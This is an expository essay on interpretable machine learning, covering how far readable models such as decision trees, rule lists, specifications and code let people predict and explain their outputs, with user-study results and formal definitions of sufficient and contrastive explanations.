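# What readable code and rules guarantee about understanding a model's behaviour

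## What it means to read a model and to understand it

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input, such as a patient's test results, into an output, such as a diagnosis. A computer usually fits the model to past examples. Many current models are neural networks, whose outputs depend on so many numerical weights that nobody can follow the calculation by eye. Other models, such as a small decision tree, a handful of rules or a few lines of source code, fit on a page. Researchers often call these models interpretable, because a person can read them.

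A *readable model* is one whose full decision procedure is a set of rules, a tree or source code that a person can read. An algorithm may have learned it from data, or a programmer or a language model may have written it. A person with the full text can draw many conclusions about the model's behaviour, but some of them only seem to follow from the text. The difference is easiest to see in small examples.

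### Four readable models

A *decision tree* tests one feature of the input at each node and gives its output at the leaf it reaches. For example, an invented tree for loan applications has three test nodes. The first tests whether the applicant has made more than two late payments. If so, the second tests income, and the tree approves applicants who earn above $50,000. If not, the third tests debt, and the tree refuses applicants who owe more than 40% of their income. Each applicant takes only two of the three tests.

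A *rule list* is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule whose condition holds decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a real one, which an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

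1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The last line is a default, so this counts as a three-rule list. Because of the word "otherwise", the third rule applies only to people who matched neither of the first two, so nobody can tell from that rule alone whom it covers.

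The rules in a *decision set* have no order, and several or none may apply to an input. For example, a spam filter might have two rules: a message with a link from an unknown sender is spam, and a reply to one of the user's own messages is not. A stranger's reply that contains a link satisfies both rules, while a friend's message that has no link and isn't a reply satisfies neither. Each rule makes sense alone, but the reader also needs to know how the system settles conflicts and what it does when no rule applies.

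The fourth kind is an ordinary program. This one, in the language Python, chooses a bin for an item:

```python
def choose_bin(item, free):
    best = None
    best_left = None
    for i, space in enumerate(free):
        left = space - item
        if left < 0:
            continue
        if best is None or left < best_left:
            best, best_left = i, left
    return best
```

Given an item of size 3 and bins with 5, 4 and 10 units free, the program picks the bin with 4 because the item would leave the least room there. The program is ten lines long regardless of the number of bins, but it takes more steps to run when there are more bins, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to follow.

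### What a reader may want to know

Readability, auditability and understanding are different things, though people often use one word for all three. A model's text is readable when a person can follow what each rule or line does. A system is auditable when someone other than its developer can examine its code, data, records or outputs. A person understands a model to the extent that they can answer questions about it correctly.

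Whether a model is public and whether people can interpret it are separate questions. COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a trade secret, but Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the vendor published it. When a large neural network's weights are public, any auditor can inspect them, but none can understand the model by reading them. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, observe that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

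Since understanding comes down to answering questions, it helps to list them. A reader may want to know:

1. what the model outputs for the input at hand;
2. why it outputs that;
3. what it would output for any other input;
4. what its terms refer to;
5. why it contains these rules and not others;
6. why it performs well, if it does.

A reader can answer the first of these from the arrest list in seconds. A woman of 22 with two prior offences fails the first rule and meets the second, so the prediction is arrest. The sequence of tests that led to this output is its *trace*.

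Explaining why the list gives an output is already harder. A 19-year-old man with five priors meets the first rule, so his trace includes only his age and sex. Yet his five priors would have led to the same prediction at any age and for either sex. Two separate reasons are therefore each enough for the output, but the rule that fired contains only one of them.

For other inputs, the reader has to combine rules. The list would have predicted no arrest for the woman of 22 when she was 20 with the same record, and it will predict no arrest again when she is 24. No single rule shows this pattern, but a reader can find it by working through every case. Three age bands, two sexes and three ranges of priors make only 18 combinations, ten of which lead to a prediction of arrest. Thirty yes-or-no features would make more than a billion combinations, too many to work through by hand.

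Readers need to know about the data to know what the terms in the list refer to. The list does not define a "prior", which could mean an arrest, a charge or a conviction, and the choice matters. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses risk scores that rely on the number of prior arrests. Where police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the arrest counts bias the scores. Creel argues that nobody can find this bias by looking at the algorithm or the code, and that finding it requires knowing how the data were produced.

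The reason the list contains these rules lies in the procedure that produced it. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is a penalty that the analyst sets. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Neither λ nor the rejected candidates appear in the finished list.

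Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data. The three rules do not explain this result. They do not show why young men or people with long records get arrested again, or whether the pattern would hold in another county. Using a model without knowing why its patterns hold can be dangerous. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care urgently might have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

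### Predicting, stepping through and knowing how it works

Researchers have defined "interpretable" in several ways, and the definitions answer different questions on the list. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". A major advantage of this definition is that researchers can test it by measuring how accurately and quickly people make these predictions. They wrote it for a small pilot study in which people assigned images to groups after seeing examples, so it did not originally concern rules or code.

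*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) treats correct prediction as the sign that someone has understood a model's rules. Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* gives two definitions, one based on predicting a model's result and the other on understanding the cause of a decision. The case of the 19-year-old man with five priors shows that these definitions are not interchangeable, because a reader can correctly predict the model's output for him but explain only half of what it depends on.

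Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, asks whether a user who has to predict a network's output may use a tool. If she may, she can run an identical copy of the network, which makes every network perfectly interpretable. If she may not, most of modern science fails the test, because it depends on instruments. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) offers a more formal version of the test, in which the prediction has to come from the user's own mental model. The user can predict the model if translating the input into human terms and applying her mental model gives the same result as running the real model and translating its output.

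Lipton divides transparency into three notions:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a tree node stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks no comparable guarantee exists.

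Lipton notes that simulatability may need to be divided further, into the size of the model and the computation needed for one prediction, because the two can differ widely. A full tree ten levels deep contains 1,023 tests, but any one input passes through only ten of them. He concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a long rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability can also mislead, because a weight's meaning can change with the other features in the model even though its label stays the same. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

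In the following chapters, simulatability means how accurately and quickly a person can work out a model's output by following its text. This definition combines Lipton's idea of stepping through a model with Kim and colleagues' measurable test.

Creel objects that being able to step from one input to one output is too weak a standard for understanding a whole model. A vast program may have a single path that anyone can trace, such as one that stops immediately with an error message, but this does not make the program transparent. She proposes three forms of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, which in her view takes more than being able to read the code. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and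 data.

The bin program shows how these kinds of transparency differ. Someone who has heard that it puts each item where it fits most tightly has functional transparency, even without seeing the code. Someone who can explain why the program needs the test for `None` has structural transparency. Both may still fail to foresee that the program can reject a bin that fits an item exactly. This happens when the bin has 0.3 units free and an earlier calculation produced the item's size as 0.1 + 0.2, because standard computer arithmetic makes that sum very slightly more than 0.3.

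Creel argues that any of the three kinds of transparency can occur without the others, and her examples from science support this. Cosmologists relied on two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, for the same kind of computation. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors that the field hadn't known about only when they compared the two sets of results. Creel's functional transparency differs from Lipton's algorithmic transparency, which concerns how a model was learned, because hers covers both the learning algorithm and the decision procedure it produces.

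### The case for readable models

Readability is still a substantial advantage. Rudin argues against building a black box (a model that is too complicated for people to understand, or that its owner keeps secret) and then adding a second model to explain it. If the second model always agreed with the first, she argues, the first would be unnecessary. If it sometimes disagrees, some of its explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which. With a readable model, people can inspect the model that makes the decisions instead of relying on a second one.

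Rudin calls the usual objection, that readable models are less accurate, a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of priors. After careful preparation of such data, logistic regression and rule lists often perform about as well as deep networks or large ensembles of trees. Her own evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which let the team correct faults in the data and drop false assumptions about it.

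Short models are also harder to misapply. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, most questionnaires will contain an error. A judge who could read COMPAS would see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge.

Rudin grants that readable models can take much more computation and expert labour to build, and that interpretability is harder to define for images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that simple model architectures will be feasible for much of clinical medicine, and sees more promise in deep networks with some interpretable components. He also points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients. Rudin's argument seems right, but it covers only the model itself. She separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and claims only the first for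 a readable model.

If these models deserve the name interpretable, something about them must earn it, and Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, tries to say what. He confines himself to the function that a trained model computes from inputs to outputs. To understand it is to grasp it, for instance by foreseeing how the output changes with the input, or by anticipating its general behaviour without calculation. A linear model has the form

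f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ.

The same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so whoever knows the model's behaviour at one point knows it at all of them. A tree has the form

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where the Rᵢ are box-shaped regions of the input space, cᵢ is the constant output in each, and I equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Here knowledge of one region tells the reader nothing about the next. A person grasps a tree from the top down, first the way it carves up the inputs and then the value in each piece.

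Räz takes these to be two separate ways of being interpretable. Lipton suspected that the term was ill-defined, but Räz replies that its meaning merely varies and is clear enough once one says which kind of model one means. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* whether all models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. On Räz's account they are not, because interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the effects of single variables become less regular, and as variables interact in more complex ways. A decision tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly, so only small trees count as interpretable, and they become gradually less so as they grow.

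## How well people predict a model they can read

In experiments on simulatability, researchers give people a model's text and an input and ask for the output. Some researchers also ask whether the output would change if the input did, or whether the rules exclude every bad outcome. People predict a single output from a small model fairly well, but often do much worse on these other questions.

### What slows readers of a decision set

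In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity make a decision set hard to follow. Their rules were about aliens, so participants could not rely on what they knew about people. One version matched an alien's symptoms to drugs, and the other matched situations, such as a weekend, to foods. An invented example in the same style is "if the alien is coughing and dizzy, or is sneezing, prescribe antibiotics or vitamins."

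Participants answered three kinds of question:

- *Simulation*: which treatment do the rules recommend for this alien?
- *Verification*: does a suggested treatment agree with the rules?
- *Counterfactual*: would the verdict on that treatment change if the alien had a different symptom in place of one of its own?

Anyone who checks a model for fairness has to work out whether a person of another race or sex would get the same prediction, which is a counterfactual question.

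The researchers recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 367 and excluded the rest, mostly for failing both rounds of practice questions. The results therefore describe people who had already shown they could work with rules of this kind.

Extra complexity made these people slower but had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy. New intermediate concepts slowed them the most. Each one, such as "feverish" defined as "sweating or flushed" and then used in the model's rules, added about six seconds, while an extra rule added only about one second. Repeating the same symptom in several rules made little difference, although designers of decision sets often try to reduce such overlap.

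People were faster when the rules repeated a concept's full definition each time instead of using its name, by about 13 seconds in the medical version and 8 in the food version. The researchers had expected named concepts to help, because they make the rules shorter. They suggest that people may prefer working through one long line to combining two short ones.

Accuracy depended more on the type of question. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, even though random guessing would get half of the counterfactual questions right. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, which may explain why complexity did not also reduce accuracy. In pilot studies, people under time pressure tended to guess.

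An extra rule may add more difficulty to a rule list than to a decision set, because each rule in a list depends on the ones before it. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were faster and more accurate at describing where a model's output changes when they were given decision sets rather than rule lists.

### Following trees, regressions and networks by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared three types of model. The first was a decision tree, shown to participants as a diagram. The second was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a yes or no. The third was a very small neural network, with three nodes in its middle layer. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through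 the arithmetic.

Each participant worked out one output from each type of model. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. Of 1,000 participants, 930 passed an arithmetic check and said that they had tried fully. Their scores were:

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
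|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50% on each question and about 25% on both. If everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed, the 77% score for the tree would mean that only a little over half of the participants had followed it.

With a worksheet, people could find a network's output more often than chance. When the input was changed, their accuracy was 54%, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They could do the network's arithmetic without grasping the function in Räz's sense, which means being able to anticipate its behaviour.

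Slack and colleagues' participants did equally well on both questions about the tree, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants found counterfactual questions harder. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Slack and colleagues asked only for the new output, while Lage and colleagues asked whether a verdict would change, so participants had to get two verdicts right and compare them.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each output. In their example tree, an input that went through five tests took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32. Participants' accuracy on trees fell as this count rose, so the same tree can be harder to follow for some inputs than for others. They found no such trend for the other two types of model, but they tested a narrower range of those. Some participants needed more than half an hour to work through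 a network.

The gap between the models may be partly due to how the researchers displayed them, since only the tree was shown as a diagram. The inputs also had names like *a* and *b*, so participants could not use knowledge of the subject. Slack and colleagues regard being able to do these tasks as the minimum for calling a model interpretable.

### Noticing when a readable model is wrong

One argument for readable models is that people can catch the models' mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model.

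The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and they either could see its weights or saw it as a black box. In the two-feature model, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so differences in people's answers came from the presentation.

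In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its prediction. Those who could see the two-feature model's weights came closest. Those who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

The test of mistakes used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom, because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Everyone who saw the model's prediction overestimated the price compared with people who had no model. But people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. Results were mixed for a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

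The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, but not for participants who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results fit this explanation, though they do not rule out others.

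People who could see a simple model's workings did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments either, although adopting its predictions outright would have improved their estimates. These findings come from members of the public using linear models for one task, so experts or users of rule lists might behave differently.

Reading the model's weights helped the researchers look for a weakness, though it did not help people who were pricing one apartment after another. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

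### Checking whether a specification rules out failure

The experiments so far concern one input at a time. Someone responsible for a robot also needs to know whether its rules exclude every bad outcome. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell this from a formal specification, a precise statement of what a system must do.

The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions that must hold over time. For example, F[0,10](at the flag) means the robot must be at the flag at some moment between times 0 and 10, and G[0,10](away from red) means it must stay away from red robots throughout that period. A planning program may produce any plan that satisfies the formula, so a reader has to consider every such plan.

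The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers:

1. The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
2. It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
3. It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it lets blue lose.

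Predicting behaviour from a readable specification is difficult because a reader may picture only one of the plans it allows. Suppose a specification requires the blue robot to be at the flag at some time and at home at some time. A reader naturally pictures the robot fetching the flag and returning. But the robot would also satisfy the specification by staying at home for a while and then going to the flag, which doesn't win the game.

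The participants were 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Participants scored better than the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. However, half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" without reading them would have scored about 50%, slightly more than the average participant did.

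Participants also leaned towards answering "valid". They were more often right than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Wrongly answering "valid" is the worse error for safety, because the reader approves a system that can fail.

Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their errors. Specification length and nesting depth had no significant effect either, though all the specifications were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

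Participants' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 who knew formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

Researchers had rarely checked whether people can use formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people can interpret them. None had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

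Earlier experiments found higher scores, but with trained people and easier questions. Siu and colleagues describe one in which students on a course about specification interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. In another, by Greenman and colleagues, students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants, who had to consider many plans and choose from three answers. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data, they found that these students and researchers were similarly weak at recognising sequences that broke the formula.

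Siu and colleagues conclude that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently interpretable to people. Their evidence is strong for the task they set, in which mostly untrained people had to rule out every losing plan. It is weaker for experts, because the study included few of them and, as the researchers acknowledge, experts seldom check specifications by hand in their normal work. The evidence also does not show how well people understand a single rule.

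### Reading programs

In ordinary programs, a short piece of code can also depend on code that the reader cannot see. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of four lines that fetch a cookie for a web address and attach it to a request. The lines are short and the names are clear, but a developer who does not know the library cannot tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or stop the program with an error.

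Software engineers have devised many metrics to estimate how readable or complex code is, such as the number of lines or the number of paths through a program. Scalabrino and colleagues compared 121 metrics with how well people understood code. Most of the metrics described the code, and the rest described its documentation or the developer's experience. Sixty-three students and professional developers each read up to eight Java methods (named blocks of code). They said whether they understood each method and, if they said they did, answered three questions about it.

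None of the metrics correlated significantly with understanding, whether claimed or demonstrated. Combining them in a predictive model helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code* (2020) also reports, from a survey of earlier work, that most results suggest existing metrics fail to capture how understandable code is.

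People also overestimated their own understanding. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reanalysed 440 of these evaluations. Participants claimed to understand the method in 304 of them, but answered three questions about it correctly in only 77 of those 304. They answered two correctly in 138, and one or none in 89 (29%).

De Silva and colleagues then trained computer models to predict the human results from features of the code. The models were rarely much better at rating a single piece of code than simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer. They did much better at predicting which of two pieces people would find easier on average, beating the baselines in 96.8% of the configurations tested. Predictions for individual developers were less consistent. Metrics may therefore help a programmer choose the clearer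 of two versions, but they give little assurance that a particular reader has understood either one.

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) start from this variation between readers in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*. They argue that understandability is a relation between a reader and a piece of code, so the same program can be understandable to one person and not to another. On this view, nobody can certify a program as understandable from its text alone. The cookie example supports this view, because those four lines are easy for someone who knows the library.

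Rong and colleagues also count language models as readers, and tested whether the models understood the same programs that people did. They report that the models' results matched those of professional developers more closely than those of students. But several models rated nearly every program as understandable, and were little better than chance at separating the programs that people understood from the others. The models tested included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer, more capable models might do better. On this evidence, researchers still need human participants to find out what people understand.

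Both newer papers use answers that Scalabrino and colleagues collected. They make the older result more precise by showing how often readers were overconfident and how much depends on the individual, but they do not test it on new readers.

### Whether training, smaller models and tools help

People might do better than these results show if they had more training, smaller models or better tools. There is some evidence for each, though the gains depend on what they need to know about the model.

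Experience seems to help. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, although the correlation was modest, at 0.28. Siu and colleagues also describe experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. In those experiments, years of experience best predicted accurate interpretation. Short courses helped people read specifications, but not interpret them correctly. Even trained participants sometimes treated a rule as relevant because it shared words with the case they were considering.

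Training in a different skill might work better. Courses in formal methods rarely include much practice at checking specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and lawyers, who learn to look for ways people could break rules. They also propose asking people which of two specifications is valid, so that they cannot simply approve whatever they are shown. Their work does not yet provide experimental support for either idea.

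There is better evidence that smaller models are easier to understand, at least for predicting single outputs. People predicted the apartment model more accurately with two visible weights than with eight, and followed trees more accurately when the path was shorter. But size is not the only factor. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found larger models easier to understand, and many readers failed to understand the capture-the-flag specifications even though they were short.

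Tools can help by directing a reader's attention, as the warning about unusual apartments did. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that lets people ask about the behaviour of an agent that has learned by trial and error, such as a simulated car. The user picks conditions from menus, for example that the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The tool turns this query into a temporal-logic formula and plays matching recorded clips. In one user study, people without technical training could understand and write such queries. In another, people with some knowledge of AI identified an agent's faults better with the tool than with a fixed selection of clips.

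The participants in those studies learned about the agent by watching clips of what it did. They did not have to read its decision procedure, which the tool treats as a black box. The clips come from past runs, so they cannot show a fault that never occurred in those runs.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) presents a system that translates English requirements into signal temporal logic and lets non-experts check and correct the translation without reading the formulas. Its evaluation includes a user study, and its main finding is that the quality of the initial translation matters much less when feedback is precise.

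*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has people judge examples instead. A user who wants a robot to pick up an item and then deliver it would accept a run in which the events happen in that order, and reject one in which they happen at the same moment. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. The program then looks for a run that the remaining formulas classify differently, and shows it to the user to judge. The user has to recognise acceptable behaviour in one run at a time, which is closer to the task that Greenman's participants did well than to the one that most of Siu's participants failed.

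## From the rule that fired to the reason for the output

Tracing an input through a readable model shows the output and the tests that led to it, but those tests may not be the reason for the output. A trace can include features that made no difference, and it can omit features that were enough on their own to produce the output, like the five priors of the 19-year-old man in the arrest list.

To separate the reason from the trace, researchers have given the word "reason" an exact definition that anyone can check against the model.

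### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Take a model κ that turns an input v = (v₁, …, vₘ) into an output c. A set X of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output:

for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any of its features is removed. An input can have several sufficient reasons, and they can differ in length. The 19-year-old man has two, {priors} and {age, sex}.

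The other definition concerns what would have to change. A set Y of features can alter the output if

there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A *contrastive explanation* is a set of this kind that would no longer qualify if any feature were removed. For the list to predict no arrest, the man would need fewer priors and a different age or sex. His contrastive explanations are therefore {priors, age} and {priors, sex}.

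Each of these families determines the other. A sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, changing that explanation's features could alter the output while the reason's features stayed fixed, but fixing the reason's features guarantees the output. A set that shares a feature with every member of a family is a *hitting set* of that family, and it is minimal if removing any feature would stop it from being one. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. In the man's case, {priors} shares its one feature with both contrastive explanations, while {age, sex} shares age with one and sex with the other.

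### When a tree's path is longer than the reason

The path through a decision tree is always sufficient for the output, because any input with the same results on those tests reaches the same leaf. But the path may include far more tests than are needed to guarantee that output. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, demonstrate this with a small tree for tic-tac-toe positions, produced by an algorithm designed to find accurate trees with few leaves.

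The tree has five features, each equal to 1 if player X holds a particular square. They are the centre (x₁), top left (x₂), bottom right (x₃), bottom left (x₄) and top right (x₅). Written as nested rules, the tree is:

```
if x1 = 1: output 1
else if x2 = 1:
    if x4 = 1: output 1
    else if x5 = 1: output 1
    else: output 0
else:
    if x3 = 0: output 0
    else if x4 = 1: output 1
    else if x5 = 1: output 1
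    else: output 0
```

For the input (0,0,1,0,1), X holds only the two right-hand corners. The tree tests all five features in turn and outputs 1. A reader who takes the path as the reason would therefore list all five. Yet features 3 and 5 are enough. To check this, hold both at 1 and try all eight combinations of the others:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₄ | Features the tree tests | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
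| 0 | 0 | 0 | all five | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | all except x₅ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | all except x₃ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₁, x₂ and x₄ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | only x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | only x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | only x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | only x₁ | 1 |

When x₃ and x₅ are held fixed, the output never changes, although the tree takes five different paths. Both features are needed, because changing either one alone turns the output to 0. So {3, 5} is a sufficient reason, and it is the only one for this input. The other three features, 60% of those on the path, are redundant.

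Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think most people would not find this pair by looking at the tree. The tree outputs 1 if X holds the centre, or at least one corner on each diagonal. The two right-hand corners are enough because they lie on different diagonals. The overall pattern is simple, but the tree spreads it over seven tests, and no single path contains it.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some trees with m features, a path tests all m even though the value of one is enough to determine the output. Suppose an alarm sounds if any of its m sensors is on, and its tree checks the sensors one by one. If only the last is on, the path records that all the others were off, but the last sensor would have set off the alarm whatever the others did. Reordering the tests doesn't help, because whichever sensor is checked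 last might be the only one on.

### When a rule's condition is not enough

A rule list can mislead in the opposite way, because the condition of the rule that fired may be too weak to guarantee the output. Consider this list:

1. If a and b, deny.
2. Otherwise, if c, approve.
3. Otherwise, deny.

For an applicant with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the second rule fires and the list approves the applicant. The values a = 0 and c = 1 are together sufficient for approval, because a = 0 stops the first rule from firing and c = 1 then triggers the second. Citing only c = 1 as the reason would be incomplete, since the first rule would deny an applicant with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 1.

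A reader can repair the explanation by adding a feature that blocks each earlier rule with a different output. This always gives a sufficient set, but it may include features that don't matter. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev give a list in which finding the unnecessary feature means reading past the rule that fired:

1. If x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1, output 1.
2. Otherwise, if x₂ = 1, x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, output 0.
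3. Otherwise, if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, output 1.
4. Otherwise, if x₄ = 1 and x₆ = 1, output 0.
5. Otherwise, if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, output 1.
6. Otherwise, if x₆ = 1, output 0.
7. Otherwise, output 1.

For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1), rule 2 fires and the output is 0. Rule 2's condition uses features 2, 4 and 6, and x₃ = 0 keeps rule 1 from firing, so {2, 3, 4, 6} is sufficient. But feature 2 is unnecessary. If x₂ were 0, rule 2 would not fire, x₃ = 0 would keep rule 3 from firing, and rule 4 would still output 0. The sufficient reason is therefore {3, 4, 6}.

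A reader might instead have used x₁ = 0 to block rule 1. That gives {1, 2, 4, 6}, from which no feature can be removed. Feature 2 is now necessary, because without it x₃ could be 1 and rule 3 would output 1. Both sets are sufficient reasons, although one is longer, and the reader's arbitrary choice at the start determines which one they find.

The definitions assume that the model gives exactly one output for each input, but a decision set does not guarantee this. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that one well-known method for learning decision sets checked for overlapping rules only on the inputs in its dataset, so new inputs could still trigger rules that give different outputs. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports that models from well-known toolkits have such defects, and links their absence to explanations that are easy to compute.

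### How much redundancy trained models contain

Hand-picked examples do not show how often redundancy occurs. *No silver bullet* measured this frequency in models learned from public datasets with standard software. Two programs, ITI and IAI, produced the decision trees, and an algorithm called CN2 produced the rule lists. IAI's trees were at most six or eight levels deep.

For each input, the researchers built the explanation a reader might take directly from the text. For a tree, this was every feature on the path. For a rule list, it was the condition that fired plus the first feature that blocked each earlier rule. A program then counted how many features it could drop while the rest remained sufficient to determine the output.

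On many datasets, at least some explanations had no redundant features, but on others, 80% or more of an explanation could be redundant. On the worst dataset for each kind of model, which is not typical, an average of about 60% of the features were redundant for IAI's trees and about 50% for CN2's lists. The figure for ITI's trees was even higher.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also looked at a larger tree that other researchers had proposed for diagnosing coronary artery disease. Its longest paths contain 19 tests. They found by hand that at least 10 of the 19 were redundant on one of these paths, which ends in a diagnosis of the disease.

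Izza and colleagues found redundancy even in trees from textbooks and research papers, and in trees that algorithms had optimised for sparsity, so it is not just a sign of a badly built tree. One published tree predicts reoffending from a person's age, number of priors and juvenile crimes. For a 20-year-old with two priors and no juvenile crimes, the path tests all three features, but the prediction would be the same if they had committed juvenile crimes. A reader of the path might wrongly conclude that the clean juvenile record affected the result.

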